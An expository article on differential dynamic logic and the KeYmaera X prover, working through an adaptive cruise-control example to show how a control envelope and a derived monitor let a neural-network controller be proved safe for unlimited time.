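# Proving neural-network controllers safe with differential dynamic logic, and comparing them with a baseline controller

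## What does it mean to prove that a controlled physical system is safe?

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal logic for proving that a computer-controlled physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, stays safe. The computer scientist André Platzer introduced it in 2007. Its formulas contain programs that can include differential equations, so one formula can describe both the control software and the motion it governs. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs. Researchers have used dL to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots, a model of train control, and parts of ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners. More recently, they have turned to neural-network controllers, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by an engineer.

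A hybrid system combines continuous physical motion with discrete decisions by a computer. The standard examples in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (Platzer, 2025) are cars, aircraft, trains and robots, though some biological and chemical processes also qualify. The problem of verifying such systems is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Proofs in dL therefore combine automatic steps with ideas that a person supplies.

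### The control loop, tests and proofs

The physical part of a hybrid system is called the plant. Sensors measure its state, the controller computes an action from the measurement, the plant moves under that action, and the cycle repeats. Most digital controllers use sample-and-hold control, which means they choose an action at intervals and hold it constant in between. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) models the open-source driving platform Autoware this way, with the steering angle and acceleration fixed for up to 0.03 seconds, the platform's default setting. During that time the controller cannot respond to what happens on the road. An action is therefore safe only if it keeps the car safe until the next decision and leaves it in a state where a safe action still exists.

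Testing examines a control loop one trajectory at a time, but the possible positions and speeds form a continuum, so any set of tests leaves almost all of them untried. For this reason, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that statistical testing alone cannot meet the European aviation regulator's objectives for learned systems. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. Their verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The danger came from particular sequences of gusts, which the simulation's random wind almost never produced.

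A proof treats position and speed as symbols, so one argument covers all their values. It can also cover unlimited time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) revisits an old example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The car never leaves the road, however long it drives, provided that its sensor errors stay within 0.25 units and the wind changes by at most 1 from one time unit to the next. The guarantee lapses as soon as the wind shifts faster than assumed.

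### Hybrid programs and what one can assert about them

Programs in dL, called hybrid programs, look like ordinary code but can also contain differential equations and choices that the program leaves open. A state assigns a real number to every variable, and a run of a program leads from one state to another.

| Program | What happens in a run |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | x takes the value of the expression e |
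| `x := *` | x takes an arbitrary real value |
| `?Q` | the run continues if Q is true and aborts otherwise |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | x follows the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| `α; β` | α runs, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | either α or β runs |
| `α*` | α runs any number of times, possibly zero |

The condition Q after the ampersand is the domain of the differential equation. Programs can include open choices because the designer often does not know, or does not want to fix, what will happen. For example, the program `a := *; ?(a ≤ 5)` covers every acceleration up to 5 that the driver or the software could choose.

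Two kinds of formula make assertions about runs. The box formula `[α] φ` means that φ is true after all runs of α. The diamond formula `⟨α⟩ φ` means that φ is true after at least one run. A small example from Ishii shows the difference. A particle starts at distance 1 from the origin and circles it under the program

```
(u := *; ?(u ≤ 0); {x' = ux + y, y' = −x + uy})*
```

With u = 0 the particle stays at the same distance from the origin, and with negative u it spirals inwards. The box formula with x² + y² ≤ 1 is true, because no permitted choice of u lets the particle leave the unit disk. The diamond formula with x² + y² ≤ 1/4 is also true, because some run brings the particle within distance 1/2 of the origin. The box formula with x² + y² ≤ 1/4 is false, because a controller that always picks u = 0 keeps the particle circling at distance 1 forever.

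Boxes express safety, and the usual safety theorem about a controlled system has the form

```
init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe
```

The standard contract is that if the initial condition holds, the system is in a safe state after any number of rounds of control and motion. Proving it means showing that it is valid, that is, true in every state. The loop may stop after any number of rounds, and the differential equation may stop after any permitted duration, so the box modality also covers the moments in the middle of a control cycle. The repetition operator (the star) sets no upper limit on the number of rounds, so the time horizon is unlimited.

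A safety proof needs an initial condition. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) notes that two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Its contract therefore assumes that the aircraft start in a region where the current advice to the pilot is safe, and it guarantees nothing for starts outside that region.

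*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) explains that a box formula covers only the runs in which every test succeeds. A controller whose tests always fail completes no rounds, so it satisfies the contract without controlling anything. Jeannin and colleagues avoid this problem with a branch that is always available, in which the system keeps its current advice.

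### A model of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control is a common benchmark in this field, and it is small enough to work through by hand. A car follows another on a straight lane, and the car in front drives at constant speed. Three quantities describe the situation:

- p is the gap between the cars, and safety means p > 0.
- v is the rate of change of the gap, so p' = v. It is negative while the rear car is catching up.
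- a is the rate of change of v, so v' = a. The controller of the rear car sets it.

A positive a makes the gap open faster or close more slowly. Full braking is therefore a = +B and full acceleration towards the front car is a = −A, with A and B positive. A clock c makes sure that the controller acts again after at most T seconds:

```
plant ≡ c := 0; {p' = v, v' = a, c' = 1 & c ≤ T}

p > 0 ∧ v² < 2Bp → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0
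```

The initial condition v² < 2Bp requires the gap p to be larger than the braking distance v²/(2B). That distance is how much a gap closing at speed |v| shrinks under full braking before it starts to grow again.

A controller that always brakes, `ctrl ≡ a := B`, satisfies the contract and is useless as a cruise control. Teuber and colleagues use a more permissive one. In the sign convention just fixed, it reads

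```
ctrl ≡ a := B ∪ (a := 0; ?C₀) ∪ (a := *; ?(−A ≤ a ≤ B ∧ C₁))
```

Full braking is always allowed, so the controller always has a permitted action. Keeping the present speed requires the condition C₀, and any other acceleration requires C₁. Both conditions depend on p, v and the cycle time T. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 50 metres, the car closes it at 20 metres per second, and B is 5 metres per second squared. Full braking then takes 40 metres. If the controller keeps its speed for one cycle of 0.1 seconds, 48 metres remain and braking still suffices. With a cycle of one second, only 30 metres would remain and a collision would be unavoidable even though the cars had not yet touched, so C₀ must forbid keeping the present speed in that case.

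The original paper's printed formulas mix two sign conventions. Its differential equation is v' = −a, with full braking as a = −B, but its formula for checking a controller's choice lists full braking as a = B, and the conditions in its appendix assume v' = a. All formulas here use v' = a and a = +B for full braking.

The initial condition also differs from the printed one by requiring v² < 2Bp, whereas Teuber and colleagues allow equality, v² ≤ 2Bp. A short calculation, not taken from a publication, favours the strict form. If a closing car starts with v² = 2Bp exactly, full braking brings v to zero just as p reaches zero, which violates p > 0.

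### Refinement

Reasoning about neural-network controllers relies on refinement, a relation between two programs. A program α refines a program β, which Platzer writes as `α ≤ β`, if β can reach every state that α can reach from the current state. For example, the controller that always brakes, `a := B`, refines the permissive controller above because it always takes one of the three branches that the permissive controller allows. Refinement can depend on the starting state, so one often proves it only for states that satisfy some condition.

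Safety carries over from the permissive program β to the specific program α. If all runs of β end in safe states, and every run of α has a counterpart among them, then α is safe too. Diamond formulas carry over in the opposite direction, from α to β. For example, the permissive cruise control has runs in which the car closes up to a comfortable following distance, but the controller that always brakes may have none. A refinement proof can therefore certify a useless controller as safe, because it doesn't show whether the controller does its job well.

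### Neural networks in the loop

A neural network here is a function from one list of numbers to another, built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W of weights, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed function to every entry. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer often omits this function. Since max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is affine (a linear map plus a constant) on each of finitely many regions of its input space. The cruise-control network takes p and v as inputs and outputs a. The smaller of two networks that Teuber and colleagues trained for this task has two layers of 64 ReLU units and more than four thousand weights. No single weight represents a braking distance or any other quantity an engineer could look up, and training adjusts all the weights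 together.

Engineers accept this opacity because they can train networks for goals that are hard to write as rules, such as a comfortable ride, low energy use or fewer unnecessary alerts, and because a network can take up much less storage than a table. The version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft chooses its advice using a table of scores that originally needed hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a thinned-out table of more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics required one under 120 megabytes. They trained a ReLU network to approximate the scores, and it took up 2.4 megabytes. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. These results are good evidence of average performance under the simulated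 conditions, but they don't show whether the network's advice could cause a collision in some encounter.

Open-loop verification, one of two ways that verification tools for networks approach this question, checks only the network's input-output behaviour. It can prove that the output stays within given bounds for every input in a given range, for example that the network brakes at no less than a certain rate whenever the gap is short and closing fast. Whether that rate is enough to prevent a crash depends on the plant, which the check leaves out.

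Closed-loop verification covers the plant as well as the network. Tools of this type start from a set of initial states and compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the network and the plant can reach together. Their guarantees hold only for a limited time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the verification problem over a fixed number of time steps. Each computed set is a little larger than the true one, and the excess grows from step to step. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a network that doses an antibiotic, and they conclude that this growing excess prevents such tools from giving guarantees for unlimited time. A guarantee for the next few seconds is of limited value for a car, which should be safe however long the trip lasts.

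dL allows the work to be divided differently. A single proof in the logic shows that a control envelope keeps the plant safe for unlimited time. The envelope is a policy that permits every action proved safe and leaves the choice among them open. An open-loop check then only has to show that the network always chooses an action the envelope permits. If the check succeeds, the safety proof also covers the network.

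Anyone who wants to replace a hand-built controller with a neural network will also ask whether the network is safer than this baseline. The contract is not enough to decide this, because a controller either satisfies it or does not. Two cruise controls may both keep p > 0 forever while one follows at thirty metres and the other at thirty centimetres. Proving that one is safer than the other requires a definition of "safer" and then a theorem about both systems together.

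## How can safety be proved without solving the equations of motion?

The most direct way to prove something about a differential equation is to solve it. Under full braking the cruise-control plant is p' = v, v' = B, and its solution is a polynomial in time: after t seconds the gap is p + vt + Bt²/2. The claim that a braking car never hits the car in front then becomes a statement about real numbers:

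```
∀t ≥ 0  (p + vt + Bt²/2 > 0)
```

Quantifier elimination is an algorithm that turns a formula of real arithmetic into an equivalent one without quantifiers. For positive B, the result here is `p > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ v² < 2Bp)`. The calculation produces the condition on the braking distance, so nobody has to guess it.

dL has an axiom for this step, which replaces a differential equation by its solution and a quantifier over time. However, most differential equations have no closed-form solution, as Platzer points out in his 2025 survey, and many of the solutions that do exist lead out of polynomial arithmetic. The equations x' = −y, y' = x describe motion in a circle, and solving them takes sines and cosines. Arithmetic with sines is undecidable, because the zeros of the sine function form a copy of the whole numbers. Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Differential Dynamic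 Logic*, give an example from mechanics. An object slows down under turbulent drag, v' = −v², and the distance it covers grows with the logarithm of time. KeYmaera X, in the version they extended, could not express logarithms, so the solution was no use in a proof.

The equation v' = −v² is much simpler than its solution. The proof rules below exploit this by working with the equation alone.

### Lie derivatives and differential invariants

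Suppose the variables x₁, …, xₙ follow the equations x₁' = f₁(x), …, xₙ' = fₙ(x), and e is an expression in these variables. The Lie derivative of e is

```
L(e) = ∂e/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂e/∂xₙ · fₙ(x)
```

It gives the rate at which e changes along the motion. Computing it takes only the ordinary rules of differentiation and a substitution. If e and the right-hand sides are polynomials, the result is also a polynomial.

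The differential invariant rule uses the Lie derivative to show that e ≥ 0 stays true along x' = f(x) & Q. It has two premises:

- e ≥ 0 is true at the start.
- L(e) ≥ 0 is true wherever the domain Q is true.

If e dropped from a non-negative value to a negative one, its rate of change would be negative somewhere in between, which the second premise rules out. The same two checks work for e > 0, where L(e) ≥ 0 is still enough. For e = 0, the second premise becomes L(e) = 0. For example, x ≥ 0 stays true along x' = 2 when x starts at 1, because 1 ≥ 0 and L(x) = 2 ≥ 0.

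The rule is easy to apply to the particle from the previous section, where x' = ux + y and y' = −x + uy, even though the solution is awkward. To show that the particle stays in the unit disk, we take e = 1 − x² − y². The xy terms cancel, leaving L(e) = −2u(x² + y²), which is non-negative because u ≤ 0.

Platzer introduced the rule in *Differential-Algebraic Dynamic Logic for Differential-Algebraic Programs* and used it to verify a collision-avoidance manoeuvre with curved flight paths. One step of that work concerns an aircraft with velocity (d₁, d₂) that turns at rate ω, so that d₁' = −ωd₂ and d₂' = ωd₁. The Lie derivative of the squared speed, d₁² + d₂², is −2ωd₁d₂ + 2ωd₁d₂ = 0, so turning does not change the aircraft's speed. The calculation is valid even if the pilot varies ω arbitrarily during the flight, when no single formula gives the solution.

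For differential equations, it is unsound to assume the invariant while checking the condition on its Lie derivative, even though an ordinary induction over program steps may assume the invariant while checking that the next step preserves it. For example, if x' = 1 and x starts at 0, then −x² ≥ 0 holds at the start but not afterwards. The Lie derivative of −x² is −2x. Assuming −x² ≥ 0 gives x = 0 and hence −2x ≥ 0, which would "prove" that x never moves. The second premise must therefore hold throughout the domain, including states where the invariant fails.

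### Cuts, ghosts and the Darboux rule

The second premise often fails at first because it needs a fact that the domain does not contain. A differential cut proves that fact separately and adds it to the domain. Suppose x' = v and v' = 1, both variables start at zero, and we want to prove x ≥ 0. The Lie derivative of x is v, whose sign is not yet known. We first prove v ≥ 0, which holds because v starts at zero and L(v) = 1, and then add it to the domain. In this smaller domain, L(x) ≥ 0 is true. The cut does not alter the motion, because the first proof showed that the motion never leaves v ≥ 0.

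Cuts do not help with a quantity that shrinks but never reaches zero. The standard example is x' = −x with x > 0 at the start. Its Lie derivative −x is negative, and Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, note that invariants and cuts alone cannot prove that x stays positive. The proof needs a differential ghost, an extra variable that exists only for the sake of the argument. Let y follow y' = y/2. Then

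```
L(xy²) = −x·y² + 2xy·(y/2) = 0
```

so xy² keeps its initial value. Since x is positive at the start, one can choose the initial y so that xy² = 1. The equation xy² = 1 then stays true, and it is impossible unless x is positive. The ghost grows at just the rate that compensates for the decay of x. Its equation must be linear in the ghost itself. A ghost with y' = y² could run off to infinity in finite time and cut the whole motion short, and the proof would then miss everything that happens afterwards.

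The Darboux rule is a reusable form of this argument. If L(e) ≥ g·e for some polynomial g, then e ≥ 0 stays true once it is true, and so does e > 0. For x' = −x, choosing g = −1 proves the invariant in one line. The rule works because, by the comparison principle for differential equations, e can fall no faster than a solution of e' = ge, which can approach zero but not cross it. Platzer and Tan derive the rule from ghosts, so users don't have to trust a new axiom.

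Their own example is a particle that spirals outwards in the unit disk:

```
x' = −y + x(1 − x² − y²)/4,   y' = x + y(1 − x² − y²)/4
```

With e = 1 − x² − y², the Lie derivative is −(x² + y²)e/2. This derivative is negative everywhere inside the disk except at the centre, so the differential invariant rule fails. The Darboux rule succeeds with g = −(x² + y²)/2. The particle keeps getting closer to the circle but never crosses it.

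### The loop rule

These rules cover one stretch of continuous motion. A controlled system goes through any number of such stretches, with a new decision before each. The loop rule covers all of them with a loop invariant J that meets three conditions:

```
init → J          J → safe          J → [ctrl; plant] J
```

The system starts in J, every state in J is safe, and one control cycle that starts in J also ends in J. By induction the system is then safe after any number of cycles.

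*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) illustrates the conditions with a cart that starts at x = 0 and must stay between −2 and 2. Its controller acts at least once every half second. It sets the speed to −1 when x ≥ 1 and to 1 when x ≤ −1, and in between it may choose any speed from −1 to 1. The safety condition, with a bound on the speed added, can serve as J. From the middle region the cart travels at most half a unit before the controller acts again, so it stays within 1.5 of the centre, and from the outer regions it moves inwards.

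For a car, J must be stronger than the safety condition p > 0, because it must also exclude states from which a collision is unavoidable.

A few axioms split the control program into parts before the rules for differential equations apply. A choice α ∪ β is safe exactly when α and β are both safe, `[α; β] P` means the same as `[α][β] P`, and `[?Q] P` means the same as Q → P. For the cruise control, this leaves one proof obligation per branch, in which a has a fixed value and the branch's test is an assumption.

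### The braking proof

The controller from the previous section may brake fully, coast at constant relative speed if C₀ is true, or choose another acceleration a between −A and B if C₁ is true. Teuber and colleagues give both conditions in their appendix. The proof below is worked out by hand for those conditions and is not taken from a publication.

The loop invariant J is 2Bp > v². The difference M = 2Bp − v² is the stopping margin. The initial condition contains J, and J implies safety, because 2Bp > v² ≥ 0 makes p positive. What remains is to show that each branch keeps M positive during a cycle. Along p' = v, v' = a, the Lie derivative of the margin is

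```
L(M) = 2Bv − 2va = 2v(B − a)
```

**Full braking.** With a = B this is 2Bv − 2Bv = 0, so the margin never changes. The differential invariant rule then closes the branch in one step, for any cycle time. With B = 5, a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the margin is 500 − 400 = 100:

| Seconds of braking | v | p | 2Bp | v² | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 50 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
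| 2 | −10 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The rear car stops closing in with 10 metres left. This distance follows from the margin without solving the equations of motion. When v = 0, 2Bp = 100, which gives p = 10.

**Coasting.** With a = 0 the margin changes at the rate 2Bv, so it shrinks while the gap is closing. The condition C₀ is

```
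2B(p + Tv) > v²
```

and it compares the squared speed with the gap that will remain after a full cycle. To use it in a proof, consider K = 2B(p + (T − c)v) − v², where c is the clock that starts each cycle at zero. K is the margin the car will have at the end of the cycle. Since p' = v, c' = 1 and v' = 0, its Lie derivative is 2B(v − v) = 0. At c = 0, C₀ makes K positive, so K stays positive. If v ≤ 0, the present margin M equals K − 2B(T − c)v, which is at least K because c never exceeds T. If v > 0, the gap is opening and M grows.

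In the state with p = 50 and v = −20, a cycle time of T = 0.1 seconds gives 2 · 5 · 48 = 480, which is more than 400, so the controller may coast. With T = 0.5 seconds, the result is 2 · 5 · 40 = 400, which is not more than 400, so the controller must not coast. After half a second of coasting, the gap would equal the braking distance of 40 metres and would close completely even under full braking.

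**Any other acceleration.** C₁ is longer:

```
2B(p + Tv + aT²/2) > (v + aT)²  ∧  (v + aT < 0  ∨  v > 0  ∨  v² < 2ap)
```

Since a ≤ B, the formula for L(M) shows that the margin shrinks while the gap is closing and grows while it is opening. Over one cycle, the margin is smallest at the start, at the end, or when the gap stops closing and begins to open. J covers the start, and the inequality before the ∧ covers the end. The gap cannot turn from closing to opening during the cycle if it is still closing at the end (v + aT < 0) or already opening at the start (v > 0). In the remaining case, v² < 2ap at the start. The Lie derivative of 2ap − v² is 2av − 2va = 0, so this quantity stays positive, and so does p. M is at least as large as 2ap − v² because B ≥ a.

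All three branches preserve J, and the loop rule yields the contract for unlimited time. The proof treats A, B and T as symbols, so it covers every car with positive values for them.

The inequality in J must be strict for the same reason as the one in the initial condition. Teuber and colleagues also print their loop invariant with the non-strict inequality, yet they report a proof in KeYmaera X, so the model they checked presumably differs slightly from the printed one. Using the strict form makes no practical difference, since it excludes only states with a margin of exactly zero.

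### What the calculus can prove

Every branch of such a proof ends in a formula of real arithmetic, which quantifier elimination can always decide. Qian and Platzer (2026) report in *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* that the general procedures have doubly exponential complexity. The arithmetic for braking is easy because it involves only a few variables and low powers. KeYmaera X sends the arithmetic to Mathematica or the solver Z3. Most such procedures return an answer without a proof, so the final theorem relies on the procedures being correct.

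dL is so expressive that no sound calculus with mechanically checkable proofs can derive all its valid formulas. Platzer has proved a weaker property called relative completeness, which means that every valid dL formula is provable if all valid statements about differential equations alone are taken as given. No further rules for loops, choices and tests are therefore needed, and proving a valid formula can always be reduced to proving statements about differential equations.

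In *Differential Equation Axiomatization*, Platzer and Tan (2018) proved that dL can derive every true invariant of a polynomial differential equation and refute every false one, as long as real arithmetic can express the invariant. The method reduces the question to arithmetic by computing repeated Lie derivatives. Take p' = v, v' = 0 and the candidate p = 0. The Lie derivative of p is v, and the Lie derivative of v is 0, so p = 0 stays true exactly if p and v are both zero now. For polynomial equations, the higher Lie derivatives eventually become combinations of the earlier ones, so a finite calculation always suffices. In a 2019 article, Platzer and Tan extended the result to equations with exponentials, sines and cosines. The reduction still works for these equations, but the resulting arithmetic may be undecidable.

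This gives a decision procedure for invariants, but it does not decide safety. The condition p > 0 is not invariant under full braking, because it later fails from some states where it holds. Full braking does preserve p > 0 from every state with a positive margin, but proving this requires finding the margin first.

Work by Platzer and Qian from 2026 goes beyond given invariants of a differential equation by considering only robust properties, which still hold under sufficiently small disturbances. They show that if a system is robustly safe over bounded time, and its sets of initial and safe states are bounded, then its robust safety has a proof in dL that an algorithm can find. For any chosen size of disturbance, a second algorithm either proves the system robustly safe or establishes that it is unsafe under disturbances of that size.

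Earlier results required some distance between the initial states and the unsafe ones. The loop rule cannot provide this distance, because each cycle starts in J and must stay in J. For example, the cart may begin a cycle at x = −2, on the boundary. The new definition permits this if the system moves into the interior immediately. Since each control cycle lasts a bounded time, a robust loop invariant then guarantees safety for unlimited time.

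This theorem does not cover the braking proof, according to a calculation not found in a publication. A car with a margin of exactly zero keeps it at zero while braking fully, so it moves along the boundary of J and never into the interior. If its brakes were slightly weaker than B, it would cross the boundary. The completeness result for invariants still covers the full-braking branch because it does not require robustness.

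In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) build robustness into the syntax by restricting the logic to a fragment where, roughly, claims must use strict inequalities and assumptions non-strict ones. They prove completeness for the fragment's diamond formulas, which assert that a system can reach some state, with no limit on time or the number of loop iterations. If a flawed controller can cause a crash that small disturbances would not prevent, and the fragment can express its model, there is a proof that the crash can happen. The theorem does not extend to proofs that a crash never happens.

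The difference between x > 0 and x ≥ 0 matters for the braking contract, although they regard it as irrelevant in practice. An engineer can avoid the problem by requiring a one-metre margin. If v² ≤ 2B(p − 1) at the start, the same Lie derivative shows that full braking keeps the gap at one metre or more.

Qian and Platzer address how much computation such proofs need. For linear differential equations and invariants built from linear inequalities, they need at most as many Lie derivatives per inequality as there are variables. The remaining questions stay within linear arithmetic, which has efficient procedures that also output proofs. They also show how dL can certify the output of unverified numerical tools. The tool computes an approximation of the motion, and a proof in dL bounds the approximation's error. In one example, the proven error over two seconds is about 0.004. The cruise-control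 plant is linear, but its margin contains v², so the braking invariant is not in the linear fragment.

### Finding the invariant

None of these theorems makes a useful invariant easy to find, and Platzer and Tan say the remaining practical challenge is to search for short ones. A computer could in principle list all formulas and test each one, but in practice the invariant often comes from a person who understands the system. For the car, the idea of a braking distance is enough to find it.

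Templates automate part of the search for an invariant. A template fixes the invariant's form and leaves its coefficients to be solved for. For full braking, the template αp + βv + γv² has the Lie derivative αv + βB + 2γBv, which is zero for all v exactly when β = 0 and α = −2γB. Setting γ = −1 gives 2Bp − v², the stopping margin. A person still had to guess that a linear term in p and a quadratic term in v would suffice. Pegasus, an invariant generator that works with KeYmaera X, combines several search methods, including a search for polynomials that satisfy the Darboux condition. KeYmaera X then tries to prove each candidate from the axioms, so an error in the search can waste time but cannot cause KeYmaera X to accept a false theorem.

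The search is also needed only once per plant and policy. Teuber and colleagues analysed the cruise control as a hybrid system once and used the resulting formulas for every network they trained, including one they retrained after the check found unsafe actions.

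## How does a proof about a permissive policy become a requirement on one network?

Any ReLU network can replace the controller in a hybrid program. Each layer becomes a series of assignments, and each unit becomes a choice between two branches, one for positive inputs and one for negative. The loop rule then leaves the same main obligation as in the braking proof, which is to show that a control cycle preserves J. The braking proof had three branches, each with a short argument. The smaller cruise-control network has 128 ReLU units, so its program has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of branches. Most never occur, but each one that does has its own formula for the acceleration. Neither a person nor a proof search can find an idea like the braking distance in the coefficients. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that including a network verbatim in a formal model typically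 makes it infeasible to analyse safety over unlimited time.

The braking proof suggests that proofs in dL can also work for controllers without readable structure. Its branch for arbitrary accelerations uses only the facts that a lies between −A and B and that it satisfies C₁, so the proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose a. The proof does need readable structure in the plant, whose equations supply the Lie derivatives, and in the policy, whose conditions express braking distances. A network only has to produce numbers that satisfy those conditions. Teuber and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem with a method called VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes).

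### The control envelope

The method starts from a control envelope with a safety proof. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent et al., 2023) notes that an envelope represents a family of controllers, so one proof can cover both a controller tuned for comfort and one tuned for energy use. The three-option cruise control is such an envelope, and the braking proof shows that it is safe, using the loop invariant J, 2Bp > v². The envelope always allows full braking (a = +B), allows coasting only if C₀ holds, and allows any other acceleration between −A and B only if C₁ holds.

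### From the envelope to a controller monitor

The envelope is a program, but tools that check networks need a formula about inputs and outputs. A method called ModelPlex performs the conversion. Let a⁺ be the acceleration that some controller has chosen. The envelope permits this choice if at least one of its runs ends with a = a⁺, which is a diamond formula:

```
⟨ctrl⟩ a = a⁺
```

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, prove that a formula of this kind is true exactly when the program can make the transition in question. They then use the proof rules of dL to remove the program from the formula. For the cruise control, a few lines suffice. A diamond formula about a choice is true if it is true for at least one branch, so each branch contributes one alternative:

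| Branch of the envelope | Condition on a⁺ |
|---|---|
| `a := B` | a⁺ = B |
| `a := 0; ?C₀` | a⁺ = 0 ∧ C₀ |
| `a := *; ?(−A ≤ a ≤ B ∧ C₁)` | −A ≤ a⁺ ≤ B ∧ C₁ with a⁺ in place of a |

Joining the three conditions with "or" gives the controller monitor. It contains no programs, differential equations or quantifiers, so evaluating it for given values of p, v and a⁺ takes only simple arithmetic. KeYmaera X derives such monitors automatically and proves them correct.

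The monitor is correct if it implies the diamond formula, even if the converse does not hold. For more complicated envelopes, ModelPlex may simplify the monitor to a stricter condition, which can reject some actions that the envelope permits but never accepts one that it forbids.

Checking the loop invariant after each decision can miss an unsafe decision, because the decision does not immediately change the quantities in the invariant. Mitsch and Platzer explain this with a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m, so the invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ m. The controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds, and the envelope permits −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε. Suppose the tank is half a litre short of full and ε is one second. An inflow of one litre per second could overflow the tank before the next decision, yet the invariant is still true when the controller opens the valve. The monitor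 limits the inflow to half a litre per second. The cruise control has the same problem, because J depends on p and v, and a decision about a does not immediately change either of them.

ModelPlex was designed to check a system's decisions while it is running. VerSAILLE uses the same formula to check the decisions for every input before the system runs.

### The mirror program

A theorem about the network also needs a representation of the network in dL. Teuber and colleagues first describe it by a formula κ that is true exactly when the output variables hold the network's output for the given inputs. Take, for illustration, a network with a single ReLU unit that brakes in proportion to the closing speed, a = max(0, −v)/4. Its description uses an auxiliary variable h for the unit:

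```
κ ≡ ∃h (((v ≤ 0 ∧ h = −v) ∨ (v > 0 ∧ h = 0)) ∧ a⁺ = h/4)
```

A larger network needs more auxiliary variables and far more coefficients, but the construction is the same. The formula then becomes a program:

```
mirror ≡ a⁺ := *; ?κ; a := a⁺
```

The program picks an arbitrary value for a⁺, continues only if this value is the network's output, and assigns it to a. Teuber and colleagues call this program the nondeterministic mirror of the network, although the test leaves only one possible value. The definition also requires κ to have a solution for every input, which excludes controllers that satisfy every safety contract only because their tests always fail.

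With the mirror in place of the envelope, the safety claim about the network is

```
init → [(mirror; plant)*] safe
```

The mirror gives the claim in this formula a precise meaning, but the proof does not work through κ.

### The requirement on the network

The network must choose an action that satisfies the monitor in every state where the invariant is true. For the cruise control, with C₀ and C₁ written out and a⁺ as the network's output for the inputs p and v, this means

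```
2Bp > v²  →    a⁺ = B
             ∨ (a⁺ = 0 ∧ 2B(p + Tv) > v²)
             ∨ (−A ≤ a⁺ ≤ B
                ∧ 2B(p + Tv + a⁺T²/2) > (v + a⁺T)²
                ∧ (v + a⁺T < 0 ∨ v > 0 ∨ v² < 2a⁺p))
```

Teuber and colleagues' expanded requirement has a misprint in its full-braking part, so the version above combines their separate conditions with the strict invariant.

A verification tool looks for a violation, which is an input that satisfies the query `J ∧ ¬monitor`. If no such input exists, the network meets the requirement.

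The requirement tightens as the gap shrinks, as the following values show for a closing speed of 20 metres per second, A = B = 5 metres per second squared and T = 0.1 seconds.

| Gap in metres | Stopping margin 2Bp − v² | Accelerations that satisfy the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | −5 to 5 |
| 43 | 30 | above −2.45, up to 5 |
| 42 | 20 | above 0, up to 5 |
| 41 | 10 | above 2.48, up to 5 |
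| 40.1 | 1 | above 4.75, up to 5 |

At this speed the one-unit network outputs 20/4 = 5, which is full braking and always allowed. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second it outputs only 2.5, which is a violation when the gap is 10.1 metres. This state lies in J, because 2Bp = 101 and v² = 100. After one cycle the gap is about 9.11 metres and the closing speed is 9.75 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes about 9.51 metres, so a collision is unavoidable.

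The three options overlap, according to a calculation not taken from a publication. Setting a⁺ = B turns the long inequality into 2Bp > v², which is J, so full braking satisfies the third option whenever J holds. Coasting also satisfies it whenever C₀ is true and v is not zero. The network therefore only has to satisfy the third option, except in the harmless case where v and a⁺ are both zero. Keeping the options separate makes the hand proof easier.

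### Why the requirement is enough

The soundness theorem assumes that the envelope's safety contract is valid, that J is a loop invariant for the envelope, and that the monitor is correct. If a sound verification tool then finds that no input satisfies `J ∧ ¬monitor` for the network, the contract is also valid with the mirror in place of the envelope. The proof uses induction on the number of control cycles to show that J holds after each one.

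The initial condition implies J, so the system starts in J. Now suppose it is in J after n cycles. The mirror sets a to the network's output. Since the query has no solution, this output satisfies the monitor, and by the definition of a correct monitor, the envelope has a run that sets a to the same value. The plant then moves as it could have under the envelope. The envelope's proof includes J → [ctrl; plant] J, so the system is also in J after n + 1 cycles. By induction, the system is in J after any number of cycles, and since J implies safety, it is safe for unlimited time.

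The induction shows that the network refines the envelope in all states of J. The network's behavior outside J does not matter, because the system never leaves J. Differential refinement logic, an extension of dL, can express such refinements as formulas.

No step of the induction depends on what κ contains. Teuber and colleagues prove the theorem for any controller with such a description, so it also applies to a lookup table or a hand-written program. An engineer can therefore check the baseline and the network that might replace it against the same requirement.

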